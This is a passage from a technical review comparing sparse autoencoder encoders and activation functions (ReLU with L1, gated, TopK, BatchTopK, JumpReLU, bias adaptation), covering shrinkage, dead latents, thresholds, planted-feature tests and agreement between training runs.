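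With a cutoff of 0, the ReLU measures strength correctly but fires on half of the samples without the feature. Moving the cutoff to 1 removes about two thirds of these false positives and halves the average output. Doubling the output restores the average but also doubles the spread. The JumpReLU fires on the same samples as the ReLU with a cutoff of 1 and outputs the correct strength every time the feature is on.

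The JumpReLU's advantage in squared error is smaller than the comparison with an uncorrected ReLU suggests, because its remaining false positives are strong. When the latent fires without the feature, its average output is about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the undoubled ReLU with the same cutoff. A ReLU with a cutoff of 0.5 and a scale of 1.2 has an error of 0.18, which is lower than the JumpReLU's, but it fires on 31% of the samples without the feature. A fair comparison fixes when the latent fires and optimizes each encoder's other settings. If the latent fires only when the score is above 1, the best ReLU has an error of 0.21, and the best gated encoder, which outputs 1.26 × (score − 0.57), has an error of 0.17. The jump therefore still reduces error at a matched firing rate.

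Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the case as an untested aid to intuition, with illustrative numbers. The least realistic number is the 50% firing rate. If the feature were on in 1% of samples and the two distributions stayed the same, only about 6% of firings above 1 would be correct, and no cutoff could raise precision above 23%. A jump can't make up for a score that separates present from absent features this poorly, so for rare features the encoder rows have to reduce the interference before the activation function.

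### TopK encoders

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty altogether. Their encoder computes a pre-activation for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

f = TopK(a₁, …, a_M).

The loss is the reconstruction error plus an extra term for dead latents. It doesn't penalize larger outputs, so it doesn't push a selected latent to underestimate its feature. Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU in their code so that a negative score can't produce a negative output, but they found that this made no visible difference to training because the k largest scores were almost always positive.

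They tested for shrinkage by refitting the strengths on language-model data, keeping them nonnegative. For ReLU autoencoders, the refit raised the strengths on average, as expected if the L1 penalty had lowered them. For TopK, the corrections were smaller and not consistently up or down. The refit still noticeably reduced the TopK autoencoder's error, so individual strengths were inaccurate even though they weren't biased on average. The interference term n would produce this kind of error.

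In a TopK encoder, a latent outside the top k outputs zero and gets no gradient from that sample, so a latent that never ranks highly enough stops learning. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they trained without countermeasures. On a planted dictionary, too many dead latents would leave some features without a latent to represent them.

They prevented most of these deaths in two ways. At the start of training, they set each encoder row parallel to its decoder column. They also added an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which trains dead latents on whatever the live ones have failed to reconstruct:

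1. Flag a latent as dead if it has not fired for a long time, typically 10 million samples.
2. Compute the error of the main reconstruction, e = x − x̂.
3. Reconstruct e from only the dead latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, to get ê.
4. Add ‖e − ê‖² to the loss with a small weight, typically 1/32.

A dead latent that points towards an unexplained feature therefore gets a gradient and can start firing again. With both measures, only 7% of latents were dead in an autoencoder with 16 million of them. Unlike AuxK, the gated encoder's auxiliary loss trains the gates of all the latents. AuxK's usual settings also need adjusting for small planted tests. Gao and colleagues set the number of dead latents it uses to a power of two close to half the number of dimensions, which would be 32 or 64 in a test with 100 dimensions. Under the usual rule, a test with fewer than 10 million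 samples would never flag a latent as dead.

### The problem of a fixed budget

TopK activates the same number of latents on every sample, but when planted features fire independently, the number of active features varies. With 3,200 equally common features and an average of 20 active, the standard deviation of the count is about 4.5, and fewer than one sample in ten has exactly 20 active features.

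Even with a perfect ranking, TopK would then make errors at k = 20. On samples with more than 20 active features, it drops the excess, which averages about 1.8 features over all samples, or 9% of all true firings. On samples with fewer than 20, it has the same average number of spare places, and absent features fill them whenever their scores are positive. The share of lost firings is roughly 0.4/√k, so it rises to about 18% when five features are active on average. A generator that activates exactly k features on every sample would hide this problem and favour TopK for a reason unrelated to shrinkage.

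*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes the same property at the level of a single latent. It calls ReLU an absolute activation, because whether a latent fires depends only on its own score, and TopK a relative one, because firing also depends on the other latents' scores. Under TopK, a latent with a positive score can fail to fire because other latents score higher, which the paper calls rank interference. This differs from interference in the pre-activation, because rank interference can keep a latent from firing even when its score is exactly right.

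Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number of active latents is probably not ideal and suggest constraining the average instead. They also found that allowing a trained TopK autoencoder slightly more than k latents reduced the error, but allowing many more increased it substantially. When they trained on the loss at k plus one eighth of the loss at 4k, the autoencoder worked over a wide range of counts, although it did slightly worse at k itself.

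### BatchTopK encoders

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the limit on active latents to the whole batch instead of to each sample. For a batch of n samples, the encoder pools all the pre-activations, keeps the n × k largest and sets the rest to zero. The average is still k latents per sample, but individual samples can have more or fewer, depending on how many of their pre-activations are high. The loss is again the reconstruction error plus AuxK. On language-model data, the number of active latents per sample ranged from one to more than 80. The marker that opens a text, which carries little information, was among the samples with the fewest.

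Pooling makes a latent's output depend on which other samples share its batch. Bussmann and colleagues remove this dependence after training. They record the smallest output that survived selection in each of several batches, then average these values to get a single threshold θ. A latent then outputs its score if the score is above θ and zero otherwise, so the finished encoder is a JumpReLU with the same threshold for every latent. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also trains with BatchTopK and switches to a fixed threshold at inference.

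The switch changes little if the cutoff is stable from batch to batch. With 4,096 samples and k = 32, as in one of Bussmann and colleagues' settings, each batch keeps 131,072 scores, so the smallest kept score should vary little between random batches. Smaller batches have noisier cutoffs. L0 is also no longer fixed after the switch, so more latents will fire if the new data contain more active features than the training data. A planted test should therefore measure L0, precision and recall with the threshold in place, since people will use the encoder that way.

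A shared threshold can also miss weak features. When decoder columns have length one, a correct latent for a weak feature has low scores, which may rarely exceed a threshold that suits stronger features. BatchTopK handles inputs with different numbers of active features, but not features with different typical strengths.

### JumpReLU encoders trained on L0

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave each latent a trainable threshold θⱼ and charged directly for firing. The activation is

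fⱼ = aⱼ if aⱼ > θⱼ, and 0 otherwise,

and the loss is

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of latents that fire).

The new penalty is the same for a firing of strength 0.01 as for one of strength 10. An L1 penalty would be a thousand times smaller for the weaker firing, so L1 training puts little pressure on the encoder to remove faint false positives. The new penalty also doesn't fall when an active latent reduces its output, so it doesn't cause shrinkage. The published loss omits the factor of one half.

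Like the penalty on open gates, this penalty has no useful gradient on a fixed set of samples. Suppose a latent's scores on four samples are 0.02, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.80, and its threshold is 0.10. Raising the threshold to 0.11 changes none of the outputs, so the loss stays the same and its gradient is zero. The loss changes only when the threshold crosses a score, and then it changes abruptly.

The average loss over the whole data distribution is different. Scores are spread continuously, so raising the threshold slightly always silences a small fraction of firings, and the average changes smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive its slope. With the squared error halved, it is

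∂(average loss)/∂θⱼ = (E[θⱼwⱼ·(x − x̂) | aⱼ = θⱼ] − λ) × pⱼ(θⱼ).

Here pⱼ(θⱼ) is the density of the latent's scores at the threshold, which measures how many firings a small change in the threshold would affect. The expectation is the average amount by which the latent's firing reduces the squared-error term on samples whose score is exactly at the threshold. (This equality is exact because x̂ includes the latent's output at half strength on these samples.) If the reduction is smaller than the penalty λ for firing, the slope is negative and gradient descent raises the threshold. If it is larger, the threshold falls.

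For a single feature with no interference, a borderline firing reduces the squared-error term by ½θ². Setting this equal to λ gives

θ = √(2λ).

When λ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.447, but interference raises it. If a fraction q of a latent's borderline firings are false positives, the average benefit falls to roughly (1 − 2q) × ½θ², because each false positive adds about as much error as a correct firing removes. The threshold then has to rise until borderline firings are strong and reliable enough to offset the sparsity penalty. Interference can raise the threshold even at λ = 0. In the gated paper's toy case, reconstruction error alone would set it at about 1.17, where the feature is equally likely to be on or off. Since each latent has its own threshold, latents with more interference can have higher ones, which BatchTopK's shared threshold does not allow.

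In practice, no sample in a batch has a score exactly at the threshold, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the samples whose scores are close to it. For a batch of N samples, their estimate of the slope is

(1/Nε) × the sum over samples of (Iⱼ − λ) × K((aⱼ − θⱼ)/ε),

where Iⱼ = θⱼwⱼ·(x − x̂) and K is a kernel, a function that determines how much each sample counts. Theirs equals 1 between −½ and ½ and 0 elsewhere. The sum therefore includes only samples whose scores lie in a window of width ε centred on the threshold. Other common kernels gave similar results. In code, the encoder uses the true step function to compute its outputs and substitutes an artificial slope when it computes gradients, a technique called a straight-through estimator.

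The width ε is the bandwidth, and choosing it means trading noise in the estimate against bias. Suppose the density of scores near the threshold is 0.1 and a batch has 4,096 samples. With ε = 0.001, an average of 0.4 samples per batch fall in the window, so most batches provide no signal for that threshold and the rest provide a noisy one. With ε = 0.1, about 41 samples contribute, but their scores are up to 0.05 away from the threshold, where firing may be more or less beneficial than at the threshold.

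Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a bandwidth of ε = 0.001 worked well on language-model data scaled to an average squared length of 1. Planted data need the same scaling or a different bandwidth. With 20 active features of strength 1 and random directions, the average squared length is about 20, so the scaling divides every strength by about 4.5. The equivalent bandwidth on the unscaled data would be about 0.0045. Using 0.001 there would make the window less than a quarter as wide, relative to the features.

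In JumpReLU, the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder rows, biases and decoder columns get gradients from the reconstruction error alone, as they do under TopK. Thresholds start at 0.001, so the encoder begins as nearly a plain ReLU and becomes sparser as the thresholds rise.

To avoid a search for the right λ, Rajamanoharan and colleagues offer an alternative penalty that sets a target L0:

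λ × (number of latents that fire / target − 1)².

Autoencoders trained with this penalty ended close to their target L0, so it is one way to match L0 in a comparison. But the penalty applies to each sample separately, so it also penalises variation in the number of active latents around the target. A large λ would bring back some of TopK's fixed budget.

Most of the original evidence for these designs comes from how well they reconstruct language model activations. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructions were at least as good as TopK's and better than gated ones at a given L0. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK on both models they tested. Wrong directions can also reconstruct well, so these results support the designs as ways of compressing activations but don't show that they recover true features.

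### One set of scores through each activation

Suppose six latents have the pre-bias scores in the table. The ReLU has a bias of −0.4, TopK has k = 2, and every JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 0.4.

| Score | ReLU, no bias | ReLU, bias −0.4 | TopK, k = 2 | JumpReLU, θ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 |
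| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latents firing | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The biased ReLU and the JumpReLU select the same three latents, but the ReLU subtracts 0.4 from each. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) expresses the relation as an identity:

JumpReLU(a) = ReLU(a − θ) + θ × (1 if a > θ, otherwise 0).

A JumpReLU is a biased ReLU that adds the bias back whenever it fires. A gated encoder with a gate bias of −0.4, a scale of 1 and no magnitude bias would give the same outputs. But the JumpReLU's output changes suddenly at the threshold. A score of 0.39 gives 0 and a score of 0.41 gives 0.41, so a small amount of interference can switch a borderline feature on at almost half strength. The biased ReLU's output would change only from 0 to 0.01.

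TopK drops the score of 0.45 only because two others are higher. When all six scores are halved, the two highest are 0.60 and 0.35. TopK still keeps both, but the JumpReLU keeps only 0.60 because 0.35 is below its threshold. If the original and halved vectors formed a batch, BatchTopK with k = 2 would keep the four highest scores overall, 1.20, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.45. The first vector would then have three active latents and the second would have one, as with the JumpReLU.

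TopK drops the score of 0.45, while the JumpReLU keeps it. Keeping it is correct if the score comes from a real feature, but not if it comes from interference. The activation function has only the scores as input, so distinguishing these cases requires the planted record of which features fired.

### Each activation as a penalty

Zhu and colleagues put these activations into one framework. Their starting point is the proximal operator, which takes a score u and finds the output v that best balances staying close to u against paying a penalty R:

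minimise ½(v − u)² + λR(v), with v at least zero.

The single proximal gradient step that gave the ReLU encoder applies this operator to the scores wⱼ·x, so choosing an activation function corresponds to choosing a penalty:

| Penalty or constraint | Best output for score u | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| λ times the output | u − λ if u > λ, otherwise 0 | ReLU with bias −λ |
| λ for any output above zero | u if u > √(2λ), otherwise 0 | JumpReLU |
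| At most k outputs above zero | u if it is positive and among the k highest, otherwise 0 | TopK |

When a JumpReLU latent fires, its best output is u, because any other output adds error without reducing the penalty. The loss is then λ. If the latent doesn't fire, the loss is ½u². Firing gives the lower loss when ½u² is greater than λ, so the threshold is √(2λ), the same value the gradient formula gave for a lone feature.

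The same λ therefore sets different cutoffs under the two penalties. At λ = 0.1, the L1 cutoff is 0.1 and the L0 cutoff is 0.447. An L0 cutoff of 0.1 would require λ = 0.005. An experiment that gives both encoders the same λ would compare them at very different levels of sparsity.

BatchTopK fits the framework too. *Priors in Time* (2025) treats the limits on how many latents fire as constraints, whose multipliers act as a penalty on each firing. TopK has a separate penalty for every sample, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. In the six-score example, TopK with k = 2 corresponds to a threshold between 0.45 and 0.70, and so to a penalty between about 0.10 and 0.25. For the halved vector, the penalty must be between about 0.03 and 0.06, so no single penalty produces both selections. TopK in effect lowers the penalty on samples with weak scores, which is why it fills its spare places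 with doubtful latents.

Zhu and colleagues mainly set out to question the requirement that outputs be nonnegative. Dropping it while still allowing at most k active latents gives AbsTopK, which keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. This matters for planted tests that draw strengths from a Gaussian centred on zero, because an ordinary encoder then needs two latents for each feature. Wieciech and colleagues made the corresponding change to gated encoders. On an artificial benchmark with signed features, their encoder matched an ordinary gated encoder with twice as many latents. On such data, the sign restriction could easily affect results more than the choice between ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU.

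The framework is less informative when features overlap. The proximal operator acts on each score separately, which gives the best code only if the decoder columns are orthogonal. In the earlier example with directions at 120°, the features of strength 1 and 0.4 had scores of 0.8 and −0.1. No activation in the table recovers the second feature from a score of −0.1, and TopK and JumpReLU give the first a strength of 0.8 instead of 1, even though they apply no shrinkage.

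Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the framework explains why TopK and JumpReLU outperform ReLU. In their account, a standard ReLU corresponds to an L1 penalty with λ close to zero, whereas the other two impose a sparsity constraint that does not vanish. This holds for a ReLU without a bias, but a trained ReLU encoder has a bias for every latent, and training can make each one as negative as needed. Zhu and colleagues note that the λ in the activation and the λ in the training loss can differ. The gated encoder, for example, acts as a JumpReLU but uses an L1 penalty to learn which latents to select. A ReLU encoder can also be trained without an L1 penalty.

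## The case for keeping a plain ReLU, with or without an L1 penalty

One can defend the plain ReLU while accepting the algebra of shrinkage. Shrinkage has a known form, and it affects activation strengths, which a refit can re-estimate. The L1 penalty that causes it also helps select between codes that reconstruct the data equally well. If the penalty still does more harm than good, it can be removed, because a ReLU encoder can get its sparsity from its biases alone.

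### What the penalty adds to training

The L1 penalty gives every active latent a gradient on every sample. Suppose a latent's outputs on four samples are 0.02, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.80. The two weakest outputs add little to the loss, but the penalty's slope is λ at every strength, so all four samples push the latent's bias down equally. The reconstruction error pushes the bias back up when the output on a genuine firing is too low, and usually pushes it further down on a false positive. A JumpReLU latent with these scores, a threshold of 0.10 and a bandwidth of 0.001 would get no gradient for its threshold from any of the four samples.

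The L1 penalty also separates codes that have the same reconstruction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that when columns of length one rebuild a vector exactly, their outputs add up to at least the vector's length, with equality only if every active column points along the vector. In the example with three features at 120°, when feature 1 fires alone at strength 1, the penalty is λ for the true dictionary and 1.3λ, 1.53λ and 2λ for the leaky, turned and reversed autoencoders, which also reconstruct perfectly. TopK excludes these three only if the experimenter knows to set k to 1, while the L1 penalty is lowest for the true dictionary without that knowledge.

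This advantage depends on features firing alone. If two orthogonal features always fire together at strength 1, the L1 penalty is 2λ with separate columns but 1.41λ with a single column along their sum.

### Removing the bias during training

Shrunken strengths can affect the decoder through its training updates. Each step moves an active latent's column along the reconstruction error, in proportion to the latent's output. If the columns and strengths are correct, the error is zero and the columns don't change. Under an L1 penalty, a feature firing alone leaves an error along its own direction. That error could only lengthen the column, and the length constraint prevents this. But when two features with cosine ρ fire together, the error is λ/(1 + ρ) times d₁ + d₂, so each column turns towards the other feature.

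Tolooshams and Ba (2021), in *Stable and Interpretable Unrolled Dictionary Learning*, analyse this bias in an unrolled encoder, which makes several passes over each sample. Each pass scores the dictionary's columns against the part of the sample that the current code doesn't explain, adds these scores to the code, and shrinks the result by λ. They prove bounds on the code's error. When λ is constant, these bounds include a λ term, and the bias remains even if the dictionary is exact.

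One remedy is to lower λ with each pass. The table shows this for the earlier sample, which had features of strength 1 and 0.4 at 120° and initial scores of 0.8 and −0.1. The columns are assumed to be correct, the step size is one, and λ halves with each pass.

| Pass | λ | Output for strength 1 | Output for strength 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
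| 4 | 0.025 | 0.875 | 0.275 |

With further passes, the outputs approach 1 and 0.4. If λ stayed at 0.2, they would stay at 0.6 and 0. Lowering λ is safe here because the threshold only has to exceed the remaining interference, which shrinks as the outputs become more accurate.

A standard ReLU encoder makes only one pass, so its threshold always has to handle the full interference. The closest equivalent is to lower λ late in training, but unless the encoder is kept frozen, the code may lose much of its sparsity, as it did in the Pythia experiment.

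In their other remedy, Tolooshams and Ba keep λ as a threshold inside the encoder but drop the penalty from the training loss, so the gradients come from the reconstruction error alone. They prove that the learned dictionary ends up closer to the true one than when the gradients include the penalty.

Replacing the ReLU with a jump would not remove all the bias. *NOODL* (Rambhatla, Li and Haupt, 2019) compares its method with an earlier algorithm that, like a JumpReLU, leaves every score above a cutoff unchanged. This avoids shrinkage, but interference still distorts the estimated strengths, and the learned columns keep an error of order √(k/D) for k active features in D dimensions. NOODL also removes the interference, by repeating the thresholding step on what the current code leaves unexplained. In tests with 1,500 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the earlier algorithm kept a significant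 error with 10, 20 or 50 active features, while NOODL converged to the true dictionary in those cases and with 100 active features.

Both proofs assume the initial columns are close to the true ones, so they don't show that training would find the dictionary from a random start. They also rely on repeated passes, so they support thresholding more than they support the usual one-pass ReLU encoder.

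### Bias adaptation

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, keep the one-pass encoder and train it on reconstruction error alone. Their method, bias adaptation, controls how often each latent fires by adjusting its bias directly. Each latent uses one vector as both encoder row and decoder column, with an adjustable scale on its output. Gradient descent trains everything except the latents' biases. On language-model data, the algorithm checks each latent's recent firing rate every 50 steps:

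1. If the latent fires more often than its target rate, lower its bias by 1% of its highest recent pre-activation, but never below −1.
2. If it fires on fewer than one sample in a million, raise its bias by 1% of the average highest pre-activation in its group, but never above 0.
3. Otherwise, leave the bias alone.

The target rate is therefore an upper limit. Common and rare features need different limits, so the full version, Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), divides the latents into groups. By default, it uses ten groups, with limits that fall geometrically from 10% to 0.1%. The experimenter no longer sets λ or k, but still has to choose the range of limits.

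Chen and colleagues' planted model assumes nonnegative feature strengths and four main conditions. Each sample contains at most a small, fixed number of features. Each feature's average strength when present is not negligible. The feature directions are nearly orthogonal. Finally, features rarely fire together, meaning that of the samples that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.

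Under these conditions, the data provably determine the dictionary. Any other dictionary that meets the conditions and reproduces the data exactly must have nearly the same directions, except that it may split a feature into several parts that combine to give the original.

The limit on how often features can fire together is strict, since 1/√n is only about 6% for 256 features. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery dropped sharply as the overlap in firings approached that level. A generator in which a feature fires only with its parent violates the condition completely, because every sample that contains the child also contains the parent.

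Even if the data determine the dictionary, training may not find it. Chen and colleagues prove a separate recovery theorem for a simplified version of their algorithm. They assume that the feature directions are random Gaussian vectors and that all the features are similarly common and strong enough to detect. Every latent uses a smooth approximation of the ReLU and the same fixed negative bias, within a certain range. The outputs are so small that the latents learn independently. If there are enough latents, a constant number of training steps gives every feature its own latent with high probability, and the latent's direction approaches the feature's as the problem grows.

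The theorem requires about (1/p)ˢ latents per feature for s equally strong features per sample and a firing rate of p, or a million when s = 3 and p = 1%. Simulations succeeded with only a few latents per feature. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the interaction between latents, which the theorem leaves out. Once one latent reconstructs a feature, that feature disappears from the error, so other latents stop learning it.

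The theorem covers only the latents' directions, not when they fire. Under its assumptions, a latent with a perfect direction still fires on roughly a fraction p of the samples that lack its feature. If p is 0.1% and the feature is present in 0.07% of samples, the latent's precision is only about 0.4.

Chen and colleagues also compared GBA with TopK on planted data. They built 100,000 samples, each the sum of three of 4,096 random features in 128 dimensions, and trained autoencoders with 16,384 ReLU latents. A feature counted as recovered if the angle between it and some latent's direction was at most a third of the smallest angle between any two features. That threshold is about 20° for data of this size. They tried 24 values of k between 3 and 125 for TopK. Both methods recovered nearly all the features.

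GBA's L0 also settled near the true value of 3, although no setting specified that value. But the highest ceilings ranged from 0.01% to 0.1%, and each feature was present in about 0.07% of samples, so the experimenters had already chosen roughly the right range. The test shows that a ReLU without an L1 penalty can match TopK on very sparse data, but it did not include an L1-trained autoencoder.

Unequal features were harder to recover. In a simulation with 384 features in 100 dimensions, half the features were rarer than the others. With a single ceiling, recovery of the rarer half dropped substantially once they were less than 30% as common as the others. GBA still found a good share of them when they were less than 10% as common. Grouping gave no clear advantage when the features differed in strength instead of frequency.

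On the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, GBA with a JumpReLU reconstructed about as well as TopK at the same sparsity, and better than L1 training. With a plain ReLU, it did markedly worse because, as Chen and colleagues explain, the negative biases still shrink the outputs. For L1 and TopK training, switching between ReLU and JumpReLU made almost no difference to the trade-off between sparsity and error.

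### Agreement between training runs

The best evidence for the L1 penalty on language models is that separate training runs agree more closely when they use it. Chen and colleagues trained each method three times with different random seeds, and L1 training was more consistent than TopK in all four of their comparisons and more consistent than GBA in three. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* had already reported the advantage over TopK.

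However, these comparisons covered only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of the 66,000 latents (about 200 or 33). Chen and colleagues ranked the latents by their highest activation or by how far that activation exceeded the latent's average, relative to its usual variation. Every method also used a JumpReLU, so the result supports the penalty but not the plain ReLU.

Delisle and Tan tested whole dictionaries and used ordinary ReLU encoders for L1 training. They trained L1 and TopK autoencoders on eight language models, with five seeds per setting, and counted a latent as shared if another run had a decoder column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average L0 was about 64 for TopK and between 58 and 63 for L1. On every model, L1 runs shared more of their latents (71–84%) than TopK runs did (47–67%).

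In language models, unlike in simple planted data, a single direction can hold up to 99.9% of the variance, and different TopK runs rebuild it from different latents. Delisle and Tan therefore also trained autoencoders on data with that direction removed. The table gives the percentage of latents shared between runs for four of the models.

| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 | TopK, direction removed | ReLU with L1, direction removed |
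|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.5 | 43.2 | 75.3 | 44.0 | 82.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.8 | 62.3 | 83.5 | 58.8 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8 | 70.3 | 80.5 | 67.9 | 79.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 61.6 | 74.3 | 60.7 | 74.8 |

With the dominant direction removed, L1 training still led TopK by 12 to 38 percentage points across the eight models, so that direction doesn't explain the gap.

The L1 penalty seems to produce much of this agreement, regardless of the activation. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 term to TopK training on GPT-2, sharing rose from 46% to 57% across the dictionary, and from 6% to 95% among the 50 latents whose removal most harmed the model's predictions. L0 and the error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%.

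Gated encoders, whose output strengths carry no penalty, showed a similar effect. On GPT-2, runs shared only 11% of the top 50 latents, but penalising the outputs as well raised this to 98%. These results are a good argument for some L1 penalty, but they also show that its benefits don't require a plain ReLU.

If the dictionary has room for every feature, training runs that all recover the features must agree with each other. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that runs that disagree can't all be recovering the same ground truth. If two runs each learned a feature with a cosine above 0.922 to its true direction, their columns for it would have a cosine of at least 0.7 with each other. So two runs that share only half their latents at a cosine of 0.7 can't both have recovered every feature that accurately.

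But runs can agree without recovering the true features, because they can all make the same mistake. When Delisle and Tan added a very strong L1 penalty to TopK on Pythia-1.4B, the share of the dictionary that runs had in common rose from 62.5% to 92.8%. But L0 fell from 64 to about 8, and the unexplained share of the variance outside the dominant direction rose from 23% to 54%. On planted data, two features that always fire together could lead every run to learn the same blended column.

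Runs can also learn the same columns but differ in which latents fire. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can activate different latents and still reconstruct equally well. The true and leaky autoencoders in the 120° example are such a pair.

L1 training also has some advantages on planted data, which allow a direct test of recovery. These include a higher MCC when strengths vary widely and no dead latents.

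### What a refit cannot restore

Supporters of the newer activations can reply that a refit corrects strengths but cannot restore a feature the encoder never selected. In the earlier example, where features of strength 1 and 0.15 fire together with a cosine of −0.5, the L1 code assigns them 0.825 and 0. Refitting the selected latent raises its output only to 0.925, because the missing weak feature cancels part of the strong one in the input.

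Extra latents are less of a problem for a refit than missing ones. If the directions are exact, the columns are linearly independent and there is no noise, the refit gives every wrongly selected latent a strength of zero. An L1 encoder could therefore use a small λ to select more latents and rely on the refit to remove the wrong ones.

Interference limits this strategy. In the earlier example with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, a least-squares refit would include about 400 false positives per sample. It would then have more columns than dimensions, so it would have no unique solution.

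Rambhatla and colleagues argue against relying on a separate step to estimate the code after training, because any error in the dictionary's columns makes the correct support harder to find. Refitting L1 and TopK codes can help show whether shrinkage itself causes such errors.

The guarantees for NOODL and for the falling λ also depend on finding the correct support. Both assume that every active feature's strength exceeds a fixed minimum, and Tolooshams and Ba set the initial λ to a quarter of that minimum. The early Conjecture test had no such minimum because its strengths ranged evenly from 0 to 1, so any positive λ would leave some firings too weak for the encoder to select.

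## The case that the encoder and the sparsity level matter more than the activation

A third view is that most failures to recover planted features come from the encoder and the sparsity level, so changing the activation makes little difference. ReLU, gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders all compute a score for each latent by multiplying the input by one row of weights. The activation only determines which scores to keep and whether to subtract anything from them. A single linear score can't fully separate overlapping features, and an autoencoder trained with the wrong number of active latents learns the wrong directions.

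### The amortisation gap

Classical sparse coding has no encoder, so comparing it with an autoencoder shows what a linear encoder loses. For each sample, a sparse coding algorithm searches for the code that best balances reconstruction error against an L1 penalty, usually over many passes. An autoencoder instead learns one rule and applies it once to each sample, which is called amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best ones. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every input.

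O'Neill and colleagues prove that a ReLU encoder always has such a gap when there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can fire together. Suppose, for contradiction, that an encoder returns every strength exactly:

1. When feature 1 fires alone at strength 1, latent 1 outputs 1.
2. When feature 2 fires as well, latent 1 must still output 1. Its score is linear in the input, so feature 2 must contribute nothing to it.
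3. The same holds for every pair, so each encoder row has a dot product of zero with every feature direction except its own.
4. The N × N table of dot products between rows and directions then has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, so its rank is N. But the rows and directions have only D coordinates, so the rank can't exceed D, which is smaller than N.

The published proof uses a ReLU without a bias, but the same steps work for a ReLU with a bias and for gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU encoders. With each of these activations, a latent that fires outputs a linear function of the input plus a constant, so none of them can close the gap.

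The theorem is a worst-case result. It guarantees that the encoder gets some combinations of features wrong, but the encoder could still be nearly right on most samples. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the theorem therefore doesn't contradict earlier proofs that ReLU autoencoders recover typical samples with high probability when training starts near the true dictionary. The theorem also concerns recovering the exact strengths of features. Choosing the right latents has a separate limit, which depends on how many features are active and how much they overlap.

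The rank argument also gives a minimum for the interference. Scale each encoder row so that its own feature contributes at full strength, which puts ones on the diagonal of the table. The squared entries of a table with rank D must then add up to at least N²/D, which leaves at least N²/D − N for the entries off the diagonal. If k features of strength 1 are active on average, and all features fire independently and equally often, the average variance of the interference is at least about

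k(1/D − 1/N).

With 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and 20 active, the typical variation in a score due to interference is at least 0.44. Encoder rows equal to the true directions already give 0.45, so training the rows can hardly reduce the variation. With 512 features in 256 dimensions and five active, better rows could reduce it from 0.14 to 0.10. No threshold removes the interference from the score of a feature that fires correctly.

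### What better inference gains

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on a planted dictionary of 16 directions in 8 dimensions, with exactly three features active in each sample. They compared an ordinary ReLU autoencoder with three alternatives. The first kept the linear decoder but replaced the linear encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network with at least one hidden layer. The second was sparse coding. The third was a hybrid that kept the autoencoder's decoder but searched for each sample's code separately.

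They scored each method by the average correlation between its outputs and the true strengths, called output correlation here.

| What the experimenters supplied | Output correlation compared with the ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|
| True strengths, as training targets | MLP about 0.1 higher |
| True dictionary | MLP nearly 10% higher, hybrid highest of all |
| Neither | MLP slightly higher, hybrid similar, sparse coding over 10% higher |

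When neither was supplied, the MLP and sparse coding also learned directions that were about 10% better. In a larger version of the first test, with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active, the MLP's lead grew slightly.

Half of the feature strengths in the data are negative, which complicates the comparison with sparse coding. If a latent is zero when its feature is absent and is never negative, its correlation with the feature can't exceed about 0.73, however good its inference is. This ceiling applies to both the autoencoder and the MLP, so their comparison is fair. Sparse coding allows negative codes, so part of its lead may come from representing the sign.

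O'Neill and colleagues also found that adding a bias to the autoencoder did not significantly change its reconstruction, output correlation, directions or L0. Since a bias acts as an adjustable threshold, this fits the view that thresholds matter little, at least in eight dimensions. They left TopK and JumpReLU to future work.

The advantage of a stronger encoder partly carried over to GPT-2. O'Neill and colleagues had a language model describe each latent and then predict from the description where the latent would fire. The median F1 was 0.83 for latents from the MLP and about 0.6 for latents from both the ordinary autoencoder and sparse coding. O'Neill and colleagues attribute sparse coding's low score to poor tuning.

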